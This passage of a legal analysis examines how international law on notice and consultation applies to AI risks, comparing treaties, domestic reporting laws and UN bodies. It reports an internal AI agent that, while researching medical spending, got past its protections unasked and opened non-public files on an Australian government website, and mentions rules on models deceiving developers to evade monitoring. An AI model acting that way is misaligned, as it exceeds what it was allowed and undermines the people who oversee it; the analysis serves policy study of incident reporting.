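| Sender | Launching state | State with jurisdiction or control over the activity |
| Deadline | Before each launch | No fixed time |
| Recipient | The public; the Secretary-General learns how states can get the results | The public, or competent organisations |
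| What the body passes on | No duty to forward | Should make the reports available to all states |
| What stays confidential | No exception stated | Information whose disclosure would harm essential security interests |
| Waiting period for replies | None | None |

The last row matters most to a country that wants to influence a launch. A launching state may launch the day after it publishes its assessment. Principle 6 requires states to respond promptly to requests for consultation, as far as reasonably practicable, but only about information on a failing spacecraft. In these two instruments, states accepted global reporting before an activity without accepting anything like the six-month pause in article 8.

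### Does telling a body count as telling the states?

Notice sent through an international organisation should satisfy the customary duty if the organisation passes on to the affected state what an ambassador would have delivered. The Commission let governments choose the method, and the nuclear accident convention expressly treats notice sent through the IAEA as equivalent to direct notice.

Suppose the United States sent an assessment of an AI system to an international agency in March, and the agency forwarded a two-page summary to Paraguay in May. The United States would still have to send Paraguay the full assessment and the technical information behind it. The six months should run from May, or from the day the full assessment arrived. The United States chose to send notice through the agency, so it seems fair that it should bear the delay.

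Notifying an international organisation does not fulfil the customary duty if the organisation does not pass the notice on to states. The International Court of Justice has always described the duty as one to notify other states, and article 8 gives the affected state the right to receive the assessment. An organisation has no territory at risk, so it cannot ask for consultations under article 9 as an affected state, and nothing in the Articles authorises it to waive a state's right to do so.

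Several international instruments likewise require notice to an international body in addition to the states concerned. Under the nuclear accident convention, the state of origin must notify the states at risk and the agency. The 1997 rivers convention requires notice to other states and competent organisations, and the space principles require information to go to the states concerned and the Secretary-General. Under article 198 of the law of the sea convention, a state that learns of imminent pollution damage must warn the states it thinks likely to be affected "as well as" the competent organisations. The Health Regulations and article 205 of the law of the sea convention are exceptions, because states agreed by treaty to a different arrangement.

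Customary law could come to treat notice to an organisation as sufficient if states keep accepting central recipients for dangers that cross many borders. But a practice has to be fairly uniform to become custom, and the existing models differ on who receives the notice, what it must contain and how much the organisation may keep confidential. The Health Regulations are the clearest case of notice to an organisation replacing notice to each state, but it would be hard to base a general rule on them because they deal with outbreaks, most of which begin in nature rather than in an authorised hazardous activity.

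States could agree in a future AI treaty that notice to its secretariat counts as notice to every party, and they could accept a filter like the WHO's in exchange for earlier reporting. That may be a sensible bargain, because a company or government is probably more willing to disclose a worrying test result to a small technical staff than to 192 ministries. But a treaty binds only the states that join it. If the countries that build frontier AI agreed among themselves to notify a joint secretariat, a non-party such as Paraguay would keep whatever right it had under customary law. Article 18 of the 2001 Articles, which preserves obligations under both treaties and customary law, is consistent with this.

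### Publishing to the world

A state of origin might instead publish its assessment and leave each government to read it. *Corfu Channel*, the oldest case on the duty to warn, gives this some support. The International Court of Justice said Albania had a duty both to announce the minefield "for the benefit of shipping in general" and to warn the approaching British warships of the immediate danger. A general announcement was the right way to warn ships that Albania could not identify, but it was not enough for ships that Albania could see coming.

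For AI, this suggests that the state of origin can reasonably use publication to reach states it cannot identify, but should still directly notify those it can. If tests showed that a system was especially good at attacking a type of control equipment used mainly in three countries, the state of origin should write to those three, regardless of what it published.

Publication can also be faster than official channels. On 11 January 2020, researchers in China posted the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on a public website, and laboratories around the world could start designing tests from it at once. The WHO officially received the sequence a day later. Micronesia also relied on a public file when it objected to the Prunéřov plant. The 2023 agreement on biodiversity in the high seas provides for a public platform for notices of planned activities.

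The 2001 Articles treat publication and notification as separate duties. Article 13 requires states to inform the public likely to be affected, at home and abroad, and to ask for its views. The International Law Commission lists much the same content for both duties, including the risk and the harm that might result. But an affected state that receives notice under article 8 must also inform its own public before it replies, which makes sense only if the notice goes to the government first. Article 8 also requires the state of origin to "transmit" the information to the affected state, which putting a document on a website does not clearly do.

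The practical objection to publication alone is stronger than the textual one. A government that learns of a risk only if its officials happen to find the right web page has not really been notified. The burden of searching would fall hardest on small states, whose ministries have the fewest staff. It would also be unclear when the six months began. The state of origin could solve both problems by sending every foreign ministry a one-line message with a link and a date for replies. For a global risk, publication plus such a message would come very close to notice under article 8. Space principle 4 requires slightly less, because the launching state informs only the Secretary-General.

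Reports that companies publish about their own systems do not fulfill the state's duty, though they can help a government do so. The notice must include the state's own analysis of the risk, which a company's report cannot contain if no public authority has done one.

Some information is also too dangerous to publish, such as an explanation of exactly how a system could help someone make a pathogen, or a list of unrepaired software flaws that a system had found. A state of origin could publish an assessment's general conclusion and send the sensitive parts to governments, but information shared with 192 governments is unlikely to stay secret.

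### What a state may hold back

Article 14 allows the state of origin to withhold information that is vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets, or that concerns intellectual property. The state must still cooperate in good faith and provide as much information as it can in the circumstances. The International Law Commission called this a narrow exception. It applies to notice before the activity, the exchange of information during it, and information for the public.

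The article's wording is broader than the Commission's description. Information must be "vital" to security or to the protection of secrets, but the article does not clearly apply that condition to intellectual property. A company could claim intellectual property in almost everything about a frontier AI system, including its code, its training methods and perhaps the tests it uses. If a government accepted all these claims, the notice could contain only the system's name.

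The commentary sets a minimum that prevents this. "As much information as possible" includes a general description of the risk and the type and extent of harm another state may face. For an AI system, the state of origin would have to tell other states, for example, that the system might help attackers disable power grids, and how severe the damage could be. They would also need some idea of how likely this was, since the definition of risk depends on probability. The state of origin could provide all this without revealing how the company built the system. The system's file is a legitimate secret, and keeping it secret makes other countries safer.

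The exception for withholding information became looser during drafting. In 1989 Barboza proposed to let a state withhold information on two grounds, national security and industrial secrecy. The state would have to say that it was withholding something, name the ground and, if possible, describe the risk and the measures it proposed. He worried that governments would use secrecy as a pretext, perhaps only to keep the affected state from taking part. The International Law Commission kept the two grounds in its 1996 draft but dropped the express duty to declare the withholding. The 2001 text added intellectual property as a third ground.

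Without that declaration, an affected state cannot tell whether a short assessment is complete or leaves information out. Good faith probably still requires the state of origin to mention the omission, but Barboza's rule was clearer and would be easy to put into a treaty on AI. It would also have been more useful than most of the detail that was kept, because an affected state that knows information is missing can ask why.

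An affected state also has some help if a dispute follows. In its commentary on the general duty of prevention, the Commission placed a heavier burden of proof on the state of origin than on the states that complain. A government would have trouble showing that it had taken due care without letting someone see its test results. Barboza went further. If harm had already occurred and a lack of information made its cause hard to trace, he would have let the injured state rely on presumptions and circumstantial evidence, as the Court allowed Britain to do in *Corfu Channel*. His rule would reduce the benefit of withholding information, but it would be of little use after a global catastrophe.

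The need to protect secrets is also the best reason to give an international body a real role before the activity starts. IAEA inspectors already examine nuclear material in many countries under agreements that require the agency to protect commercial and industrial secrets. Other governments receive the agency's conclusions without seeing everything its inspectors saw. An organisation with similar staff and rules could examine an AI company's tests, check the state of origin's assessment and tell all governments whether the summary they received was fair.

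Each affected state would still receive the summary and could still ask for talks, so this would not replace notice. Paraguay would also learn whether the withheld parts contradicted the published ones, which it could not find out from the United States alone. The arrangement depends on the state of origin letting the inspectors in. Article 4 requires that state to seek an organisation's help only as necessary, and a government confident in its own experts could decide that it needed none.

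## Where does notice of AI dangers go today?

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to the American company OpenAI broke into an Australian government website. No international body could have noticed, and Australia found out almost twelve weeks later, when OpenAI emailed an inbox that the public uses to report security flaws.

### The Medicare portal

The agent, whose task was to research medical spending, was an internal system without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The magazine, which the Australian Computer Society publishes, built a timeline from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June in Australia (still 18 June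 in the United States), it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures on spending under the national health insurance scheme. It retrieved non-public files there.

Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive", AP reported in *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*. He was more worried that the agent had got past the protections around it without anyone asking it to.

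| Date (2026) | What happened | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the website had a flaw | 88 |
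| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 22 September | OpenAI briefs officials on the technical details | 95 |
| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI found the incident while looking back over billions of agent runs, then took another four weeks to send the email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said it had since learned that it is better to inform people even with partial information.

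Australia lost time too. The email arrived at 2.42 am, and nobody dealt with it for a day and a half. The National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute heard only after nine days, at about the same time as the prime minister's office. Ministers were not confident they knew what the agent had done until the briefing on 22 September. Two days later the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach in New York, where he and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were attending the UN General Assembly. He said investigators did not believe the agent had accessed personal information (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference* transcript, 2026).

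The US government does not appear to have played any part. The company warned the agency directly, and the public statements of Albanese, his ministers and OpenAI mention no message from Washington. It is unclear whether Washington knew before Canberra did. It may well not have, because both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that telling anyone was at their discretion, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

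One of the two Australian inquiries that have reported since October was a rapid review by government agencies. The government accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November but did not release the findings, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes. Albanese suggested the reason was national security, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The public therefore still doesn't know why Australia's agencies missed the intrusion. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the intrusion might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email.

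A parliamentary committee ran the other inquiry, which began in August, before the Australian government knew of the breach. On 12 October it wrote to Albanese recommending that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The committee's final report makes 46 recommendations, including clear deadlines for incident reports. None of them changes the law by itself, as the law firm Piper Alderman notes in *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027.

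### Was the United States late?

Article 17 of the 2001 Articles requires the state of origin to notify the affected state of an emergency "without delay and by the most expeditious means" at its disposal, and to give it all the relevant information available. In its earlier work on international rivers, the International Law Commission explained that "without delay" means immediately on becoming aware of the emergency.

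OpenAI's conduct would clearly fail this test. Twenty-nine days is not immediate, and a company that can telephone a minister has faster means than a message to a shared inbox. Kwon's explanation would not help, because a state has to pass on the information it has even if it wants to know more. The lesson he drew from the case is close to what article 17 already requires.

Article 17 probably did not apply to the Medicare breach. It covers emergencies in activities that carry a risk of significant harm through physical consequences, and the agent read files about health spending, which caused no physical harm. Albanese called the direct implications minor but added that they might be more serious in other areas.

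A more serious breach would not necessarily have led to an earlier warning. If an agent had shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital would have noticed within minutes. But if it had copied the hospital's passwords and left everything running, the hospital would have depended on the developer to search its own logs, find the incident and report it, which took 83 days in the Medicare case.

Article 17 also binds the wrong party for this purpose, because the duty to notify belongs to the state of origin, here presumably the United States, while the company had all the knowledge. A company's knowledge does not automatically count as its government's, so on a literal reading, a government whose companies tell it nothing is never late in giving notice.

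The 2001 Articles partly close this gap, because article 5 requires states to take the measures needed to carry out the Articles, including suitable monitoring mechanisms. A government that allows dangerous activity without requiring anyone to report accidents would have trouble meeting that duty. *Corfu Channel* offers a weaker argument. The ICJ inferred Albania's knowledge of the mines partly from the close watch it kept on its coast, but it would be much harder to infer that Washington knew what was in a private company's server logs. A state in Australia's position would therefore do better to complain that the United States had no reporting rule.

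### When the victims become known afterwards

OpenAI could at least tell which country ran the Medicare website. In the breach of July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before anyone had publicly identified the source. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents four days later. Until then nobody could identify the state of origin, so no government knew it had a warning to send.

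The affected states were no easier to identify. Hugging Face is an American company with French founders, and people all over the world store models and data on its servers. Whether Brazil or Japan was affected depended on whose files the agents had reached, which nobody could know before an investigation.

By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. To find these cases, it was using AI models to search about 50 petabytes of data, which cost more than $500,000 a day. The 2001 Articles allow a state to be notified late if a diligent search at first missed it, but here the company had to do the search, which few governments could have done themselves.

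These were also warnings to organisations. If a private hospital in Chile receives one, the Chilean government hears of it only if the hospital reports it, whether by choice or because Chilean law requires it. Warning a server's owner may be the most useful step in the first hours, because the owner can fix the flaw. But it doesn't notify the state, and a government that knew of 30 such warnings in its country would see a pattern that no single hospital could.

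### What domestic laws require

Laws requiring developers to report AI incidents to a government are recent. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

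The law counts four kinds of event as critical. Two involve death or injury, either after someone steals or tampers with a model's files or after the developer loses control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, even if no one is harmed. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

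New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law but gives companies 72 hours to report. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Their developers must report serious incidents without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines for these reports. Companies have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

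| | California | New York | European Union | Australia (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death, injury, catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer | Much the same | Death, serious harm, or disruption of critical infrastructure | Misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, among others |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Not yet set |
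| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office, and national authorities as appropriate | Australian government |
| Duty to tell other countries | None | None | None outside the EU | None announced |

California's office may send reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law does not mention foreign governments. Starting in 2027, the office will publish an annual summary with the companies' names removed, which is too late and too vague to serve as a warning. The EU may share confidential information with foreign regulators if it has a confidentiality agreement with them, but it has no duty to. Within the EU, a report to the AI Office comes closer to notifying many states at once, because the Office serves all 27 members.

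None of these laws would clearly have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach. Nobody died, no infrastructure stopped working and the agent apparently opened no patient records. It is not publicly known whether the agent deceived OpenAI. If California's rule had applied, the company would have been about two weeks past the deadline on 10 September, and it would have reported to the Californian government rather than the Australian government.

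A report to Sacramento could still matter in international law. A state answers for all its authorities, including regional ones. In the *LaGrand* case of 1999, which concerned a German citizen on death row, the ICJ held that the governor of Arizona had to act in line with the international obligations of the United States. By the same reasoning, the United States arguably knows what California's emergency office knows. The time for giving an emergency warning could start to run when the report arrives, even if nobody in Sacramento tells the State Department. For this reason alone, the federal government has an interest in arranging to receive such reports.

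Australia plans to have a new regulator penalise AI companies that do not rapidly notify its government. The affected state would write its right to notice into its own law and enforce it against foreign companies, without waiting for the state of origin to act. OpenAI and Anthropic told the parliament that they would welcome a reporting law, and a company that wants Australian customers has good reason to comply. A country with few customers and no regulator would gain much less from copying the law.

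Companies' own promises also favour the state of origin. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to publish how they manage severe risks. They said they would share details too sensitive to publish with trusted actors, including their home governments, but they made no promise about other governments.

### Could a system card count as notice?

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing the tests it ran, the dangers it found and the safeguards it added. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 warned that the model could help capable attackers, and any foreign ministry could read it the day it was published. A US official might therefore argue that other states have already been notified.

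This argument is partly right. A good system card contains much of the assessment and technical information that article 8 calls for, and it does not matter that a company did the testing. In its commentary on article 7, the International Law Commission expected that operators would normally carry out the risk assessment under state guidelines. It presumed that the state would designate an authority, governmental or not, to evaluate the assessment, and would accept responsibility for that authority's findings.

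No public authority endorses the conclusions in a company's system card, and a private company's statements are not the state's unless the state adopts them. California now requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, but that requirement does not make the company's opinion the government's. If a card turned out to be wrong, the United States could say it had never vouched for the card.

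The card also comes too late for other states to influence the release decision, because developers usually publish it on the day of release. Some systems never get a card, because cards accompany released models. The agent that entered the Medicare website was an internal system, so a government that read every published card would have had no warning of it.

The US government could turn a card into proper notice with little extra work. It would need a draft of the card some months before release. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models by agreement with companies, could check the main findings and add its own analysis. The State Department could then send the result to other governments with a deadline for replies. Companies would object most to the months of waiting, as they would under any version of article 8.

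In the meantime, a state that has received no notice can use a developer's model card to help document its request under article 11. A developer's own finding that its model can help attackers break into computers is much better evidence than press reports. The requesting state would still have to show why its own territory was at risk, for example by listing which of its power companies run the kind of software the model is good at attacking.

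### Which international bodies could receive a warning?

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. The first is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts summarize existing research on AI's risks and benefits in a yearly report. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The report must inform policy without prescribing it. The panel's mandate covers only non-military AI and doesn't include receiving governments' warnings or investigating incidents.

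The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a meeting of governments and other interested groups. The Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. An annual conference can't handle a warning that has to arrive within hours, but it could be a good place to agree on who should. On 23 September 2026, the day before Albanese announced the breach, Altman and the heads of other AI companies urged the UN to regulate AI, according to AP. By then OpenAI had known about the Australian incident for six weeks.

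The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs two AI reporting schemes. In the first, it asks AI developers to describe how they manage risks under a voluntary code that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. The OECD publishes the answers, which cover a company's general practices rather than a particular danger. The second is a common format for reporting AI incidents, published in February 2025. It lists 29 items of information, seven of them mandatory, so that reports from different countries can be compared. The OECD also tracks incidents through news stories. These tools could provide a format for notices, but the OECD has no power to demand a notice, and China is not a member.

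The network of national AI institutes has the right expertise, but its work does not oblige one institute to warn another. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. The members run joint tests and try to make their methods comparable. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that describes a research group. Australia and the United States are founding members, but Australia's institute learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI's email, nine days late.

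The network may still gain a role through national laws. According to Piper Alderman, the Australian committee suggested that developers training models abroad could meet its demand for independent evaluation through the network. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests some American models before their release, which may be the closest thing to prior notice that any foreign government now receives. But the companies must agree to the testing, and most countries have no institute that a company would want to work with.

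Governments already have a channel for warning each other about dangerous software, though it is not specific to AI. In 2024 the UN set up a directory in which each government can list a diplomat and a technical expert for other governments to contact about serious cyber incidents. More than 100 states have joined. The directory provides only contact details, and states write and send any warnings themselves. The United States could have warned Australia in August through these contacts or through the close ties between the two countries' intelligence agencies, so the lack of a channel did not prevent a warning.

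The newest channel links the United States and China, which build most frontier AI. After a summit between President Trump and President Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The governments could not agree on a name for the talks, which Washington called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. The channel can carry emergency warnings only between the two governments, and the announcement included no commitment to tell anyone else.

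| Body or channel | Can it receive a warning? | Does it pass warnings on to other states? |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | No, it reviews research | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | Not in time, it meets once a year | No |
| OECD | Only voluntary reports from companies | Publishes companies' answers |
| Network of AI institutes | Informally | No duty |
| UN cyber directory | Gives contacts for sending one | No, states write to each other |
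| US–China channel | Yes, between the two | No commitment announced |

The directory and the US–China channel could both carry a warning within hours but, unlike the nuclear accident convention, neither obliges anyone to warn a third country. The first thing missing for AI is a rule on what a government must report.

### Proposals for escalating incidents

The published proposals for such a rule differ mainly in what triggers a report. Australia's rapid review recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of incidents that include "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". Misaligned behaviour means an AI system acting in ways its users did not intend. The review also recommends that companies report near misses. This trigger would have covered the Medicare breach because it depends on the system's behaviour, not on how much harm followed. It could also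 produce a very large number of reports, since agents often do unintended things, most of them trivial.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), by O'Brien, Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank, proposes a scheme for reporting dangerous capabilities. Anyone who found that a model could do something dangerous would report it to a coordinator in the US government, who would pass the finding to the agencies and companies best placed to defend against it. The idea comes from how security researchers report software flaws, privately and before publication. Of these schemes, only this one could work before any incident, so it is the closest to the purpose of article 8. The paper designs it for one country, but the coordinator could also notify foreign defenders, such as engineers in Portugal if a model turned out to be good at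 attacking a make of water pump they use.

A third approach relies on red lines, meaning things an AI system must never do. In March 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, proposed a list in Beijing that included copying or improving itself without human approval and autonomously carrying out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. In Venice that September, the group called on national safety authorities to agree on incident reporting, "tripwires" that call for action when a model crosses them, and a global plan for severe incidents. The signatories included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and Andrew Yao, a leading computer scientist in China who has also won the award.

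By that standard, the Medicare breach would not have required an international warning, because it caused no serious loss. Lowering the red line to include it would probably be a mistake. A better design would have companies report misaligned behaviour to one competent authority, which would look for patterns and alert other governments if the danger was serious or could be repeated elsewhere. The Health Regulations filter reports of outbreaks in roughly this way. Under such a system, Washington and Canberra might have been the only governments told of the Medicare incident, but every government would have been told that similar agents had entered many organisations' systems.

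### Why states and companies might not report

One objection is that warnings can do harm, because a useful warning about a cyber incident describes the flaw that the agent used, which helps criminals until the flaw is fixed. OpenAI shared the flaw with Services Australia, which closed the website and moved the data. If OpenAI had also told 192 other governments that week, one of them might have used the flaw or leaked it. The danger is greater when the flaw is in widely used software. In October 2026, after researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language, Australia had to take down several government websites for urgent repairs.

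Affected states may want secrecy as well. The tabled messages show Australian officials worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before their government was ready. This is a reason to warn states in stages, first the one whose system is vulnerable and then the others once it has fixed the flaw. The delay would usually be days. The same reasoning would not justify keeping quiet about an AI system that is still at large, since other countries would need the warning to protect themselves.

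Rivalry is a harder problem. If Washington reported that an American agent had broken into a well-defended network, Beijing would learn how capable American agents are. If the agent had escaped human control, Beijing would also learn what American companies cannot yet control. China would have the same reasons not to report its own failures. Governments may also suspect that a rival's "accident" was an attack, and treat a warning as an admission or a trick.

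Rivals have still agreed to warn each other when they thought silence was more dangerous than disclosure. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. Each feared that the other would mistake an accident for an attack and strike back. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign power grid by accident could cause the same mistake, so the US–China channel has a similar purpose. This reasoning covers incidents that could start a war between the two countries, but it gives neither much reason to warn third countries such as Paraguay.

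Companies have weak incentives to report. If Kwon was right that the breach might never have been discovered, OpenAI could probably have stayed silent without consequences. Telling Australia led to a rebuke from the prime minister, a parliamentary hearing and calls for legal action. Australia is also considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm. Another company that found a similar incident in its logs this year could reasonably conclude that reporting it would hurt the company.

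Heavier penalties for failing to report an incident would help only if someone could detect the failure. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, doubts that fines work, because the companies are too rich to be deterred by them. The committee's plan to place evaluators inside the companies, with access like an employee's, addresses detection. An evaluator who could read the logs might have found the incident in June. But if the evaluator reported only to the company's home government, other countries would be no better informed.

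The other remedy is to make reporting safer. The Australian committee recommends barring regulators from using information in compulsory incident reports to impose penalties, though they could still investigate on their own and punish what they find. Similarly, American pilots report their mistakes to a confidential system that NASA runs, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot files promptly. This works partly because NASA does not regulate pilots. An AI company that reported to one country would want the same protection in the others, since a warning that Australia passed to the EU could otherwise lead to a fine there. Providing that protection would require agreement between countries.

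Until governments agree on such protection, companies will probably report first to the governments that can punish them for not reporting, which are mostly those with large or rich markets. A government whose hospitals run old software, and whose market is too small to matter to OpenAI, would depend on the company's goodwill or on a warning from the US government.

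## How should unequal exposure shape consultation?

A country whose hospitals run old software is in more danger from an AI system that is good at cyberattacks than a country that has just replaced its computers. If the risk is significant in both, the 2001 Articles entitle both to the same notice, because the Articles have no separate category for states at greater risk.

The size of the risk to each state matters once consultations begin. Suppose a system's expected toll is 5 deaths per million people in one country and 500 per million in another, and both figures are above the threshold. Article 9 requires the states to seek solutions "based on an equitable balance of interests", and the country that expects 500 deaths per million has a much larger interest at stake.

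A state of origin could save itself work by confusing whether a country must be consulted with how much priority it should get, and so leave out a moderately exposed country because others are worse off. Global risks give another reason to keep the two questions separate. If nearly every state crosses the threshold at once, the threshold no longer helps the state of origin decide whom to listen to most carefully, so it needs another way to set priorities.

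### Which factors help a vulnerable state?

Article 10 lists six factors for balancing the states' interests. The International Law Commission modelled the list on a convention about international rivers and gave no factor priority. The list is open, so the states can add other factors they consider relevant. This lets a vulnerable country argue its case, but it also lets the state of origin stress the factors that suit it.

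Factor (a) of article 10 includes the degree of risk, which helps the most exposed countries. It also covers the means of preventing, minimising or repairing the harm, and since nobody can repair mass deaths, that should count in their favour too. However, article 10 does not specify whose means count. A state of origin could argue that a country worried about cyberattacks can protect itself by updating its software. That may be true of a rich country, but a government with only a few engineers would have to reply that a remedy it cannot apply is not "available" to it.

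Factor (b) can be the most damaging to a small country. It compares the activity's overall social, economic and technical advantages for the state of origin with the potential harm to the affected state. Suppose an AI system is worth $100 billion to the American economy and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone on Earth. For an island of 100,000 people, the expected toll is 10 deaths. At $10 million per life, that comes to $100 million, or a thousandth of the benefit, so the comparison favors the United States even though the island's whole population is at risk.

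The result reverses if the United States adds up the harm to everyone else. About 7.9 billion people live outside the country, so the expected harm abroad is 790,000 deaths, or $7.9 trillion at the same value per life, which is 79 times the benefit. A government that consulted small countries one at a time could find that the benefit exceeds the harm to each one and wrongly conclude that the project is justified overall.

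Since article 2(e) allows for several affected states, the harms to them can be added together. The Commission illustrated factor (b) with a 1927 German ruling on the waters of the Danube, in which the court considered both the injury to one side and how it compared with the other side's gain. That dispute involved only three German states, so the ruling gives little guidance on 192 states.

Factor (c), on harm to the environment, is less relevant to most of the AI outcomes people fear, but the Commission used it to bring in the precautionary principle. A country that cannot prove how exposed it is could invoke that principle to ask for cheap safeguards, although how far the principle applies beyond the environment is disputed.

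Factor (d) is how much each side is willing to contribute to the cost of prevention, which favours rich countries. The Commission thought it might be reasonable to expect more costly and effective measures from the state of origin if affected states offered to pay. If Norway offered to pay for extra tests of an AI system and Malawi could not, Norway would have a better claim to the tests, even if Malawi were in greater danger.

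But under the Commission's approach, the operator or the state of origin bears the basic costs, and an affected state normally contributes only when it wants more protection than the state of origin is bound to provide. Malawi would therefore owe nothing for the basic protection. The two governments could still disagree about where basic protection ends, and the state of origin would have most of the experts.

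Factor (e) compares the cost of prevention with the economic viability of the activity. The Commission thought that preventive measures should not cost so much that the activity stops being viable. A company could use this to argue against a long delay, but the argument would be weak if its revenue were in the tens of billions. The factor also includes the possibility of carrying out the activity elsewhere or by other means. Moving a data centre would protect nobody, but using "other means" could help a vulnerable country. The Commission's example is replacing one chemical with another, and a developer could similarly release a version of its system without the most dangerous abilities.

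Factor (f), the standards that the affected state applies to the same or comparable activities, looks the least favorable to a country with no AI law. Most countries have no rules on frontier AI because nobody develops it there, so a state of origin could ask why it should meet a standard that the affected state does not have.

The Commission's June 2001 draft commentary gave this argument some support, saying that in general it "might be unreasonable" to demand a much higher standard of the state of origin than the affected states applied themselves. It made an exception for a highly developed state of origin, which would apply its own stricter rules.

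The Commission left this passage out of the final commentary, which directs states to consider the standards of the affected state, other regions and international practice, particularly when the states concerned have no standard of their own. A country without an AI law could therefore rely on the reporting rules of California or the European Union. This reading is also fairer, because a country is not careless for lacking rules on an industry it does not have.

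In its 2025 climate opinion, the ICJ treats a state's capabilities as a key factor in how much care it owes. By the same reasoning, the United States and China would owe a great deal of care over AI, whatever standards other countries apply. But the Court also held that the rules on state responsibility do not vary with the injured state's category or status. A vulnerable country therefore gets no special rules after a breach, which makes consultation beforehand more important to it.

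### What only the affected state knows

The state of origin cannot weigh these factors on its own because, as the commentary to article 4 recognises, an affected state may know its own weak spots best. An American laboratory can measure how well an AI system attacks a particular water-pump controller, but only the Portuguese water companies know how many of those controllers they use and whether their staff could work the pumps by hand.

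Consultation helps states find out how large the risk is, as well as negotiate what to do about it. A state of origin that consults only the countries it already believes are most exposed would miss those whose weaknesses it has not heard about.

Affected states may be unable or unwilling to provide this information. Some do not have it because their governments have never listed the software that hospitals and power stations use. Governments that have such a list have good reason not to share it, since it would help an attacker, and the state of origin might be a rival or fail to keep the list safe.

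The Articles handle the second problem badly. The Commission expected both the affected state and the state of origin to share useful information under article 12, but the security exception in article 14 protects only information vital to the national security "of the State of origin". In practice, nobody would expect Portugal to hand over a full list of its weaknesses, and a summary would probably satisfy the duty of good faith. A treaty on AI could easily give both states the same exception.

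### A two-level model from the high seas

States have already agreed on a rule that combines notice to everyone with closer attention to some. It is part of the agreement on biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction, usually called the High Seas Treaty, which applies to the parts of the ocean outside every country's waters. The treaty took effect on 17 January 2026, 120 days after it reached 60 ratifications, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes High Seas Treaty entering into force as conservation milestone*.

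China and Japan were among the 83 countries that had ratified the High Seas Treaty by then, according to The Independent's *What is the High Seas Treaty?*. The United States had signed but not ratified the treaty, so it could attend meetings only as a non-voting observer. The treaty had 100 parties by 23 September, according to High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026).

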